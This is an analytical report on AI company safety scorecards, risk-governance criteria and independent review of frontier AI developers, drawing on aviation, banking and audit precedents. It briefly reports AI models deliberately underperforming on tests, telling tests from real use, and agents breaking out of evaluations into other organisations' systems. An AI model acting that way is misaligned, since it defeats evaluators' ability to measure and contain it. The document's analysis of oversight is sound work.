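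Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and fell to a C in 2026 when its score dropped by 0.03. If five reviewers grade a domain, one of them marking OpenAI a full letter lower is enough to cause that drop. The 2026 edition is also inconsistent, giving OpenAI a C+ in one place in the text and a C in the table.

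The "governance and accountability" domain is also narrower than its name suggests. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. Decision rights and audit fall mainly under one indicator in the domain on safety frameworks. Readers can therefore learn little from Anthropic's B for governance and accountability about who could stop one of its releases.

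SaferAI uses fixed weights and reads fewer documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 25% if it covers it partially, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher gave the first scores for governance, another gave them for everything else, and two more checked the results. They published quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can find the exact judgments they disagree with. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

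The two scorecards overlap because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, although its own panel decided the grades. If both criticise a framework for the same gap, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations.

### The study of 12 safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The median score for risk governance was 20%. Anthropic scored highest at 49%, followed by OpenAI at 35%. xAI (16%), Meta (15%) and Google DeepMind (12%) scored below the median, and Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, scored lowest at 7%.

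| What the framework should describe | Companies scoring 10% or less, out of 12 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| How the company decides whether to go ahead | 2 | 75% (six companies) |
| People who can challenge management | 7 | 50% (OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA) |
| An executive risk officer | 8 | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Internal audit of AI risks | 9 | 50% (Microsoft) |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 9 | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) |
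| A management risk committee | 10 | 90% (G42) |
| A central risk function | 10 | 50% (NVIDIA) |

Most of the frameworks explain how the company reaches a decision, but few give anyone the job of objecting to it. Of the 12 companies, eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer and seven scored zero on having internal audit. The researchers concluded that no company had an established central risk function. NVIDIA got half marks because it mentioned teams with authority to manage risk but didn't explain their roles. All 12 companies scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

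A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted mature governance practices available from other industries, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If they are right, a developer could fix most of its governance gaps now.

Some of the best provisions may have been easy to write, however. G42, an Emirati company, came second on governance with 38%, partly because it promised annual external audits. The researchers acknowledge that companies outside the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they promise. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Readers can check G42's scores against the published reasoning, and probably should before citing them.

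Several of the frameworks have changed since the study scored them, so its percentages describe an earlier set of documents. The study used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before the rewrite that dropped the company's pledge to pause. Anthropic's 50% for that commitment would presumably fall now, while its score for oversight might rise because the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a new role in approving outside reviewers. According to the Future of Life Institute, all five frontier developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's now covers the use of models inside the company, and Meta's has more detail on how it identifies risks. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

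### From a sentence to a score

Google DeepMind's score on one criterion shows how much can depend on wording. One of SaferAI's 20 governance criteria is whether a committee advises management on decisions involving risk. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named three councils that could do this, joined by "and/or". SaferAI gave the company 90% on this criterion, according to a table of July 2025 scores published by the Future of Life Institute.

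That criterion is one of six in a group that makes up 20% of the governance score. It contributed 90 × 1/6 × 0.20, or 3 percentage points, to a governance score of only 16%. Governance is a quarter of the overall score, so the sentence naming the councils added about three-quarters of a percentage point to the total.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind replaced the names of the three councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered its score on the criterion, and its governance score fell to 12%, partly because of this change. The new score would be the same whether the councils had kept meeting as before or Google had abolished them.

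The original 90% was also generous, because the criterion gives credit for having a committee, even one co-chaired by the company's chief operating officer. Stelling and colleagues accept this limitation and say their scores measure whether commitments are present, not their quality.

### What documents miss

There is still a good argument for grading documents, because outsiders can hold a company only to promises they can read, and California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. When Google DeepMind removed the councils' names, the public lost something it could have checked, even if nothing changed inside the company. But the threat of a fine also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, and a company is unlikely to overrule them to save a few points on a scorecard.

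Grading only the framework produces odd results. OpenAI got 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, although it had published a full whistleblowing policy in a separate document. xAI got 75% because its framework promised to protect whistleblowers. xAI also got 75% for reporting its risks to the public, although it had released its Grok 4 model without a safety report after committing to share its test results.

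The Future of Life Institute's panel also considers companies' conduct. It found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising Meta. But the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) partly attributed the gap between leaders and stragglers to limited disclosure.

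Companies can raise their grades from the Future of Life Institute by publishing more. The institute lists ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort", many of which involve publishing a framework or a whistleblowing policy. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, though a developer could reject that call and still have an independent safety function.

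### Disagreements between graders

| Developer | SaferAI study, risk governance | Future of Life Institute, governance and accountability, December 2025 | Same domain, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Meta | 15% | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- | C- |

SaferAI and the institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree on the order below that. SaferAI puts Google DeepMind last of the five, while the institute puts it third. Stelling and colleagues regard such differences as complementary because each scorecard measures something different. That is fair, but it means that "governance score" has no settled meaning, and anyone who quotes one needs to check what went into it.

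SaferAI's scores also vary over time. In July 2025 it gave OpenAI 75% each for having people who can challenge management and for using external auditors. In the later study these scores were 50% each, while OpenAI's score for its decision rules rose from 50% to 75%. Both sets of scores apparently describe the same framework, dated April 2025. The changes largely cancelled out, so OpenAI's total moved only from 38% to 35%. If individual scores can shift by 25 points without a new document, the 3-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind is too small to matter, but the 37-point gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is much harder to dismiss.

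The institute's grades can also obscure its reviewers' opinions. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the July 2026 edition, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel may have judged that Anthropic's new external reviews outweighed the loss of its pledge to pause, or different reviewers may have graded the domain. Outsiders cannot tell, because individual grades are confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened pledges, which a reader of only Anthropic's grades would have missed.

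### Whether banking's structure is the right test

Many of SaferAI's governance criteria would be familiar to a bank examiner. They include a risk officer, a risk committee, internal audit and regular reports to the board. The studies of American banks in the financial crisis give some reason to think this structure helps. But Credit Suisse would probably have scored well on most of the 20 criteria in 2020, a few months before Archegos defaulted.

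None of the 20 criteria, as SaferAI words them, covers who can dismiss the risk officer, how long the post has been empty or how often executives overrule the officer. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, whose advice management can ignore. The Future of Life Institute saw the same group as a weakness and recommended removing leaders' ability to override it. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although the company had given the post to a co-founder who also directed research.

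Scorecards can also underrate a developer's oversight, since a small developer whose whole board examined every release would lose marks for not having a risk committee. SaferAI reduces this problem by giving separate credit for oversight bodies outside the board, and Anthropic's Trust earned 75% on that criterion. But nobody appears to have tested whether developers that score well on these criteria go on to have fewer accidents.

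### The scores and the events of 2026

OpenAI led the risk assessment domain of the July index because, according to the Future of Life Institute, it tested for more kinds of danger and worked with a wider range of outside testers. On the day the index was published, OpenAI restarted the cyber evaluations it had interrupted, and four days later its agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The reviewers could not have known about the earlier warning signs because OpenAI had not made them public. The domain covers which tests a company runs but has no indicator for whether the company can contain the models it is testing.

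Among the five frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic have the highest scores from both graders, and they are also the only two whose models are known to have broken into other organisations' systems in 2026. This overlap is not a reason to distrust the scorecards. If scores and incidents were unrelated, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that the two companies with incidents were the top two of five. OpenAI and Anthropic also run extensive cyber tests on very capable models, and a developer that never searched its records would appear to have had no incidents.

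Some of the graders' warnings were closer to what went wrong. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute recommended assessing the risks of internal use beforehand. SaferAI had given OpenAI zero for internal audit, and an internal audit might have picked up how staff handled the alerts in May and June. But six other companies also scored zero for internal audit, and the institute found internal use under-examined across the industry, so these warnings could not be used to predict which company would have an accident.

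The most successful prediction may have been about xAI, the only company with an F for current harms in December 2025. By the next edition, reviewers were criticising it over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of others, including children. The F was based on safety tests and xAI's record. Its governance grade was a D, the same as Meta's, so in this one case past conduct was a better guide than governance.

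Two later events at OpenAI give conflicting evidence about whether the scores have predictive value. In July the reviewers found that OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers did not match its policy, and in October it fired three safety researchers. However, the reasons for the firings are still in dispute, and the reviewers had criticised Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba for the same mismatch. The reviewers had also criticised OpenAI for weakening its commitment to pause, yet it paused work several times between August and September. There are too few developers and incidents to settle the question.

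### Responses and influence

Few companies seem to have responded publicly to their scores. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so its objection is reasonable for some indicators, such as those on monitoring. But it could publish a whistleblowing policy as easily as its rivals could. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said Mistral had not replied to repeated requests to complete the survey. xAI did not complete it either, though it had done so for earlier editions.

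The Future of Life Institute wants its index to put reputational pressure on companies. Stelling and colleagues also expect public assessment to encourage improvement, but they offer little evidence. Of the four works they cite, three are about corporate reputation or the shaming of corporate offenders, and the fourth is a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian adolescents, presumably cited by mistake.

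There seems to be no documented case of a developer changing its governance because of a score. Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ after it published a more detailed framework, but the company was also preparing for new laws in Europe and the United States. Z.ai had indicated by December 2025 that it was working on a plan for existential risk, but it still got an F in that domain in July 2026. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks in 2025 in ways that lowered some of their SaferAI scores. SaferAI had been publishing ratings since October 2024, so any pressure from the ratings did not prevent these revisions.

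## Do independence standards work without agreed risk criteria?

Scorecards give developers credit for appointing people to judge risk, but those people also need a way to decide when a risk is too high. A risk criterion is a stated level or test that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk. Aircraft engineers, bank supervisors and auditors work with criteria of this kind, whereas AI developers mostly have written descriptions of worrying abilities. A sceptic could therefore argue that standards borrowed from older industries will do little for AI:

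1. An independent reviewer works by comparing evidence with a criterion.
2. Nobody has agreed on a criterion for catastrophic risk from AI.
3. The available tests are too weak to show whether a model would meet one.
4. An independent reviewer can therefore add delay or ceremony, but not safety.

If a release needs the head of safety's approval and only the board can dismiss her, she can refuse without fearing for her job. But suppose tests show that with the model's help, novices' scores on a virology planning exercise rise from 30% to 45%. Without agreed risk criteria, she has no standard for deciding whether 45% is too high. A cautious person might refuse the release and a more relaxed one might approve it, and neither could prove the other wrong.

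### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

The best-known numerical criterion comes from aviation. A failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure in about 114,155 years of operation.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure comes from an overall aim of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

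Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers combine the known failure rates of its parts. If an aircraft has two flight computers but needs only one, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion, assuming they fail independently. That meets the target, which a single computer would miss by a factor of 10,000. A reviewer can check the failure rates and the arithmetic, and can look for a shared power supply whose failure would disable both computers.

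Even aviation does not apply its probability rule to all safety equipment. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that certain cabin safety equipment is exempt because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a probability. The FAA instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability for this equipment. OpenAI's rule that certain training runs must have monitoring is similar, since it requires a protection without anyone having to estimate the chance of a disaster.

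The target also depends on judgment about which failures are catastrophic. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would react quickly. The one-in-a-billion target therefore did not apply to the failure behind both 737 MAX crashes. Regulators were still revising the criterion decades after they introduced it. *System Safety Assessments*, a rule the FAA issued in August 2024, standardised the criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls. In new guidance, the agency also tells manufacturers to document how quickly they expect pilots to respond to failures.

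### Capital ratios and accounting standards

Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank's common equity, roughly the money its shareholders would lose first, must be at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted for risk. A bank with $100 billion of weighted assets and $4 billion of common equity is $500 million short, even if its chief executive is sure that its loans are sound.

A bank can pass this test and still be in danger. Silicon Valley Bank reported a ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, a few months before it failed. The rules allowed it to leave out the losses it would have made by selling its bonds.

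Accounting standards are mostly rules about what a company can record and when. A software company that sells a two-year subscription cannot count all the money as this year's revenue, and an auditor can catch a violation by reading the contract. She has to use more judgment when the company estimates how many customers will never pay.

| Criterion | What a reviewer compares with it | Where judgment remains |
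|---|---|---|
| Aviation's one-in-a-billion target | Failure rates of parts, combined by calculation | How severe each failure would be |
| Bank capital ratio | The bank's equity and its weighted assets | How to value and weight the assets |
| Accounting standards | Contracts, records and estimates | Uncertain future losses |
| AI capability thresholds | Test results and expert opinion | What the threshold means, and how much the tests missed |

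Agreed criteria are also not enough by themselves. Gujarat had an exact legal limit for particles in smoke, but auditors whom the factories chose and paid still reported false readings. Enron's auditor had extensive accounting standards to apply but lacked independence from Enron.

### How AI thresholds differ

The sceptic's second premise is largely true. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2025 that developers usually define theirs by describing a catastrophic scenario, and give little explanation of why they drew the line there. Anthropic was one of the more explicit developers, and modelled its levels loosely on American rules for handling dangerous germs.

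Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible. The thresholds often ignore who might want to cause the harm and what else would stand in their way. Safety engineers, by contrast, normally define risk by how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. In British nuclear regulation, for example, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

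Developers also set different conditions. Meta's "uniquely enable" test, which Stelling and colleagues quote, is narrower than OpenAI's High threshold, which covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model that helped a chemistry graduate make a toxic gas might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's if another company's model already offered similar help. Meta's framework rules out releasing a high-risk model, while OpenAI's allows release with sufficient safeguards.

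OpenAI also requires a risk to be measurable before its framework tracks it. This keeps the framework practical but can exclude dangers that nobody knows how to test for.

Some developers do set thresholds by benchmark scores. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, among them. A score is easier to check than a description, but it still measures ability. A score of 60% on a set of virology questions does not show how close a model is to causing an epidemic.

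### Baselines and totals

Many developers judge marginal risk, the danger a model adds compared with a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 paper lists several baselines in use, including what people can do without AI, the company's previous model and competitors' models. A baseline that moves can hide a growing danger. If each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can all meet that limit while the risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level.

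European transport regulation similarly requires a new system, such as a railway signal, to be at least as safe as the existing one. That comparison is safer than one between AI developers, because a developer can pass by comparing its model with a competitor's more dangerous one while still adding to the total risk.

Frameworks also tend to treat each danger separately. A model just below the thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and automated research may pass all three, although someone might reasonably consider the combined risk unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' rules for adding up risks were often missing or only implied.

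These differences matter more because developers can revise their own thresholds. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion after rating a model as medium risk, and Anthropic narrowed a security standard shortly before a release. In aviation, the FAA can change the target, but a manufacturer such as Boeing cannot.

### Why nobody has chosen a number

Part of the difficulty is that multiplying probability by severity doesn't give usable results for the worst outcomes. If a company accepted a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, which no regulator would knowingly accept from a consumer product. If the company also counted the loss of all future generations, the expected harm could be unlimited however small the probability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the related point that even a negligible chance of an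 existential catastrophe appears to produce an infinite severity.

One response is to ban certain things outright. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes intolerable-risk thresholds and "red lines" as an emerging area that draws on arms control and humanitarian law. A red line against releasing a model that can spread copies of itself without permission would not require an estimate of expected deaths. But governments would have to agree on the line, and a reviewer would still need a test for whether a particular model had crossed it.

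There is more agreement about which harms to worry about than about how much risk to accept. Most frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI. California's law defines a catastrophic risk by the number of deaths or the cost of the damage an event would cause, but neither the law nor the frameworks set a maximum probability for such an event.

### What weak tests can show

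Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between AI models' test results before release and their behaviour in the real world. Some benchmarks reward shortcuts. Models have learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use, and in experiments some have deliberately performed badly on tests. Testers also cannot anticipate everything that millions of users will try.

The tests are, however, better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. A model that breaks into a well-protected computer during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, may be hiding it, or may have been given the wrong tools. OpenAI could announce in September 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, but it would be much harder to establish that another model was safely below it.

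A reviewer can adjust for this by requiring more evidence of safety than of danger, as stopping boundaries in clinical trials often do. The EU's Code of Practice has a related requirement that developers leave a safety margin for tests that underestimate a model, later improvements, and safeguards that users find ways around. Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 paper found that developers' thresholds often lack such a margin. An independent reviewer could insist on one without knowing exactly how large it should be.

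### Vague criteria and interested judgment

The first premise is too strong, because a reviewer can contribute something even with a vague criterion. Two honest people will calculate nearly the same capital ratio for a bank, even if one of them is paid to help it grow. But they could read the virology results and disagree about whether the help to novices was meaningful. An executive with a launch planned soon is likely to find reasons to think it was not. The vaguer the criterion, the more the result depends on who applies it, which is a reason to choose that person carefully.

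Boeing's classification of MCAS supports this reply. The one-in-a-billion target left little discretion once an engineer had classified a failure as catastrophic. Boeing had discretion over the classification itself, which it made while it had a commercial reason to avoid extra scrutiny.

The sceptic can answer that independence removes financial bias but leaves others. A reviewer may refuse too often, because newspapers might blame her for an accident but would rarely notice a useful model that she had held back for no good reason. Her background matters as well, since a virologist and a software engineer could reach different conclusions for reasons unrelated to money. This is a fair criticism, and it justifies using several reviewers who must write down their reasons, but not giving the judgment back to the person with the largest financial interest in the answer.

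### Reviewers who came before their criteria

If independent review had to wait for agreed criteria, several older industries would never have started it:

- Britain required registered companies to appoint auditors in 1844, but its accountancy bodies did not issue their first formal accounting standard until 1971.
- In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to have outside experts review whether thousands of drugs already on the market worked. The agency published detailed criteria for adequate evidence in 1970.
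- Central banks set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974. It agreed its first international minimum for bank capital in 1988.

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) call for a permanent board to maintain audit standards for AI. They note that independent bodies maintain the standards in accounting, nuclear power, aviation and medicines, so that those standards are more than the industry's own habits. They want the AI board to be permanent because a fixed standard would soon be out of date. In less than a year, they point out, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to interpret images and then the ability to generate them.

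The British case also supports the sceptic's view. In the 1920s the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company used hidden reserves to make years of losses look like profits. Its auditor approved the accounts with a brief, uninformative note about the reserves. No clear rule prohibited the practice, so he could defend his approval, and a jury acquitted him in 1931 after hearing that other companies did the same. Parliament restricted secret reserves in the late 1940s, partly because of the scandal. The audits eventually contributed to a better criterion, but only after shareholders had gone about a century without one.

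AI may also lack the kind of data that other industries used. Engineers derived aviation's target from records of real accidents, and bank supervisors have centuries of failed banks to study. Comparable records for AI would require catastrophes that everyone hopes will never happen. Independent reviewers could still collect reports of near misses, such as agents escaping from test environments, and compare how developers interpret the same results. A standards body could use this evidence, though it would not produce a reliable estimate of the chance of a disaster.

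### Checking a company against its own rules

An independent reviewer can also use a criterion set by the company under review. For example, she could check whether OpenAI's staff meet their 30-minute deadline for dismissing an alert or pausing the activity.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make such checks a central part of their proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare developers' practices with their own policies, with regulations and with good industry practice. They would probably find some shortfalls. Bengio and colleagues cite a study showing that AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments better than others.

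A company can comply fully with a weak policy, or write one so vague that nobody could break it. For example, a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" gives an auditor nothing to check. Lehman also set its own risk limits, and raised them when they became inconvenient.

The reviewer can limit this problem by reporting on the rules as well as on compliance with them. She could publish a list of promises too vague to test and a list of every change the company made to its rules after seeing a model's results. Neither task requires her to know the right threshold. The public would still have to decide whether a clear, well-kept promise was good enough.

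### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, developed the worry about ceremony most fully in *The Audit Society* (1997). He was writing about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. He argued that when auditors could not easily judge the quality of the work itself, they tended to examine the systems that managers used to control it. Organisations then built records and procedures for auditors to inspect, which could reassure people whether or not the work improved.

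This could happen at an AI developer. An auditor who cannot tell whether a biology test would reveal a dangerous ability can still confirm that the team ran it, that a manager signed the report and that someone filed it correctly. If she issues a clean report and the company cites it at the launch, the public may conclude that the model is safe, when the audit showed only that staff followed the procedure. Manheim and colleagues call this safety-washing and think that external audits without credible standards could encourage it. Brundage and colleagues, who want many more audits, also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

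HBOS collapsed despite its many committees and reports, so Power's account deserves to be taken seriously. But missing a procedure can itself be dangerous. Before the Hugging Face attack, a reviewer could have asked only who could approve restarting OpenAI's cyber evaluations and what evidence they had seen. Those are questions about process, but she would have learned something important about safety from the answers.

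Power's criticism applies most strongly to audits that cannot produce a bad result. One way to check for this is to count how often a reviewer reports a failure and look at what the company does about it. If five years of audits contained no serious criticism of any developer, readers should suspect that the audits are a ritual.

### Scarce experts and the cost of delay

Independent review also requires experts whom developers need. Suppose 40 people in the world could design a good test for deceptive behaviour and 30 of them work for developers. If 15 of those 30 moved to a new review body, independent review would improve, but the developers might build worse safeguards. Training more evaluators would eventually ease the shortage. Brundage and colleagues describe increasing the number of auditors without lowering their quality as one of the most urgent challenges.

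Delay can hurt a developer even when the reviewer is right to be uncertain. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that postpones a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. If a careful developer waits three months for an inconclusive review while a careless one releases a similar model, customers may switch to the careless one. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

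The objection is weaker if a law requires every developer in a market to wait. It also does not apply to every kind of independence. For example, protecting a head of safety from dismissal causes no delay until she objects to something, and then the length of the delay depends on her authority.

### A worked example of tests and independence

A calculation with invented figures shows how measurement and independence affect each other. Suppose developers plan 100 releases, 10 of them unsafe. A reviewer with weak tests flags 60% of the unsafe releases and 40% of the safe ones, while one with good tests flags 90% and 10%.

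An independent reviewer stops every release she flags, while an insider stops only a third of the releases she flags because she has to get along with colleagues who want to launch.

| Who reviews | Unsafe releases stopped (of 10) | Safe releases stopped (of 90) | Unsafe releases that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider with weak tests | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Independent reviewer with weak tests | 6 | 36 | 4 |
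| Insider with good tests | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Independent reviewer with good tests | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The second row partly supports the sceptic. The independent reviewer stops 42 releases, and only one in seven of them is unsafe. Choosing 42 releases at random would have stopped about four unsafe ones, so her tests add only about two. Executives would soon have a good argument for taking away her authority, and she could lose the independence she started with because her tests were weak.

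But better tests alone improve safety even less. When the insider's tests improve, she stops three unsafe releases instead of two. The business benefits most, because she holds up three safe releases instead of 12. A company could spend heavily on evaluation, publish impressive results and still release most of its unsafe models.

The choice between the second and third rows depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The independent reviewer with weak tests stops three more unsafe releases than the insider with good tests, but also 33 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than 11 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, which is probably true for a model that could help kill thousands of people but may not be for one whose worst fault is giving bad financial advice.

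Compared with the insider with weak tests, independence alone stops four more unsafe releases and good tests alone stop one more. Together they stop seven more, two more than the separate gains combined, and hold up three fewer safe releases. Partial progress also helps. If the insider with good tests acted on two-thirds of her flags, she would stop six unsafe releases, as many as the independent reviewer with weak tests, and only six safe ones.

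The example is simplified in ways that could favour either side. An insider who acts on a third of her flags would probably pick the clearest dangers, so she might stop more than three unsafe releases. But colleagues might fight hardest for the most capable models, which could also be the most dangerous. Nobody can know in advance how many releases are unsafe, so a real developer could not fill in the table.

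Still, it suggests where to look for improvements. Insiders often have better tests because they know the model and have access to it, while outsiders have more freedom to act. A developer can share the insiders' tests and records with outsiders, or give insiders more protection. Protecting insiders may be quicker, especially if they learn most by working beside the people who build the models, as the case for integrating safety staff into research suggests.

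### Standards that can start now

The elements of independence depend on agreed criteria to very different degrees:

| Standard | Dependence on agreed risk criteria | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Job protection for the head of safety | Very low | A rule on who can appoint, move and dismiss her |
| Confidential reporting | Very low | A trusted recipient and protection for the reporter |
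| A record of overrides | Low | Someone to write down the objection and the reply |
| Reserved staff and computing power | Low to medium | A rough idea of which tests are necessary |
| Internal audit of the company's own rules | Medium | Rules clear enough for someone to break |
| Power to withhold approval | Medium | Reasons in writing, and a way to settle unclear cases |
| A stopping rule for one training run | Medium to high | A threshold that the developer and reviewer fix beforehand |
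| Certification, or an audit opinion that a model is safe | High | A shared criterion and tests that can show whether a model meets it |

A pilot can report that two charts look alike without knowing the acceptable rate of aviation accidents. Likewise, an AI engineer can report that a supposedly isolated test is connected to the internet without knowing the acceptable rate of AI catastrophes. A board can also refuse to let management dismiss a head of safety the week after she objects to a launch. The directors only need to recognise that the timing is suspicious, even if they cannot tell whether her objection was correct.

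A stopping rule needs a criterion, but only the people involved in one training run have to agree on it. They do not have to settle what other developers should do or how much risk society should tolerate.

Certification requires much more. The FAA can issue a type certificate because it has a long list of requirements and accepted ways of showing that a design meets them. A certificate stating that an AI model posed an acceptable risk of catastrophe would seem as authoritative as a type certificate, but without the calculations to support it. People might rely on it too much, and the developer would have a strong incentive to encourage them.

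When accountants cannot give an opinion, they can instead do an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which the client and the accountant agree on specific checks and the accountant reports the findings without drawing an overall conclusion. An AI auditor could likewise report how often staff had missed the 30-minute deadline without giving an opinion on whether the company's models were safe, and readers could judge for themselves how concerned to be.
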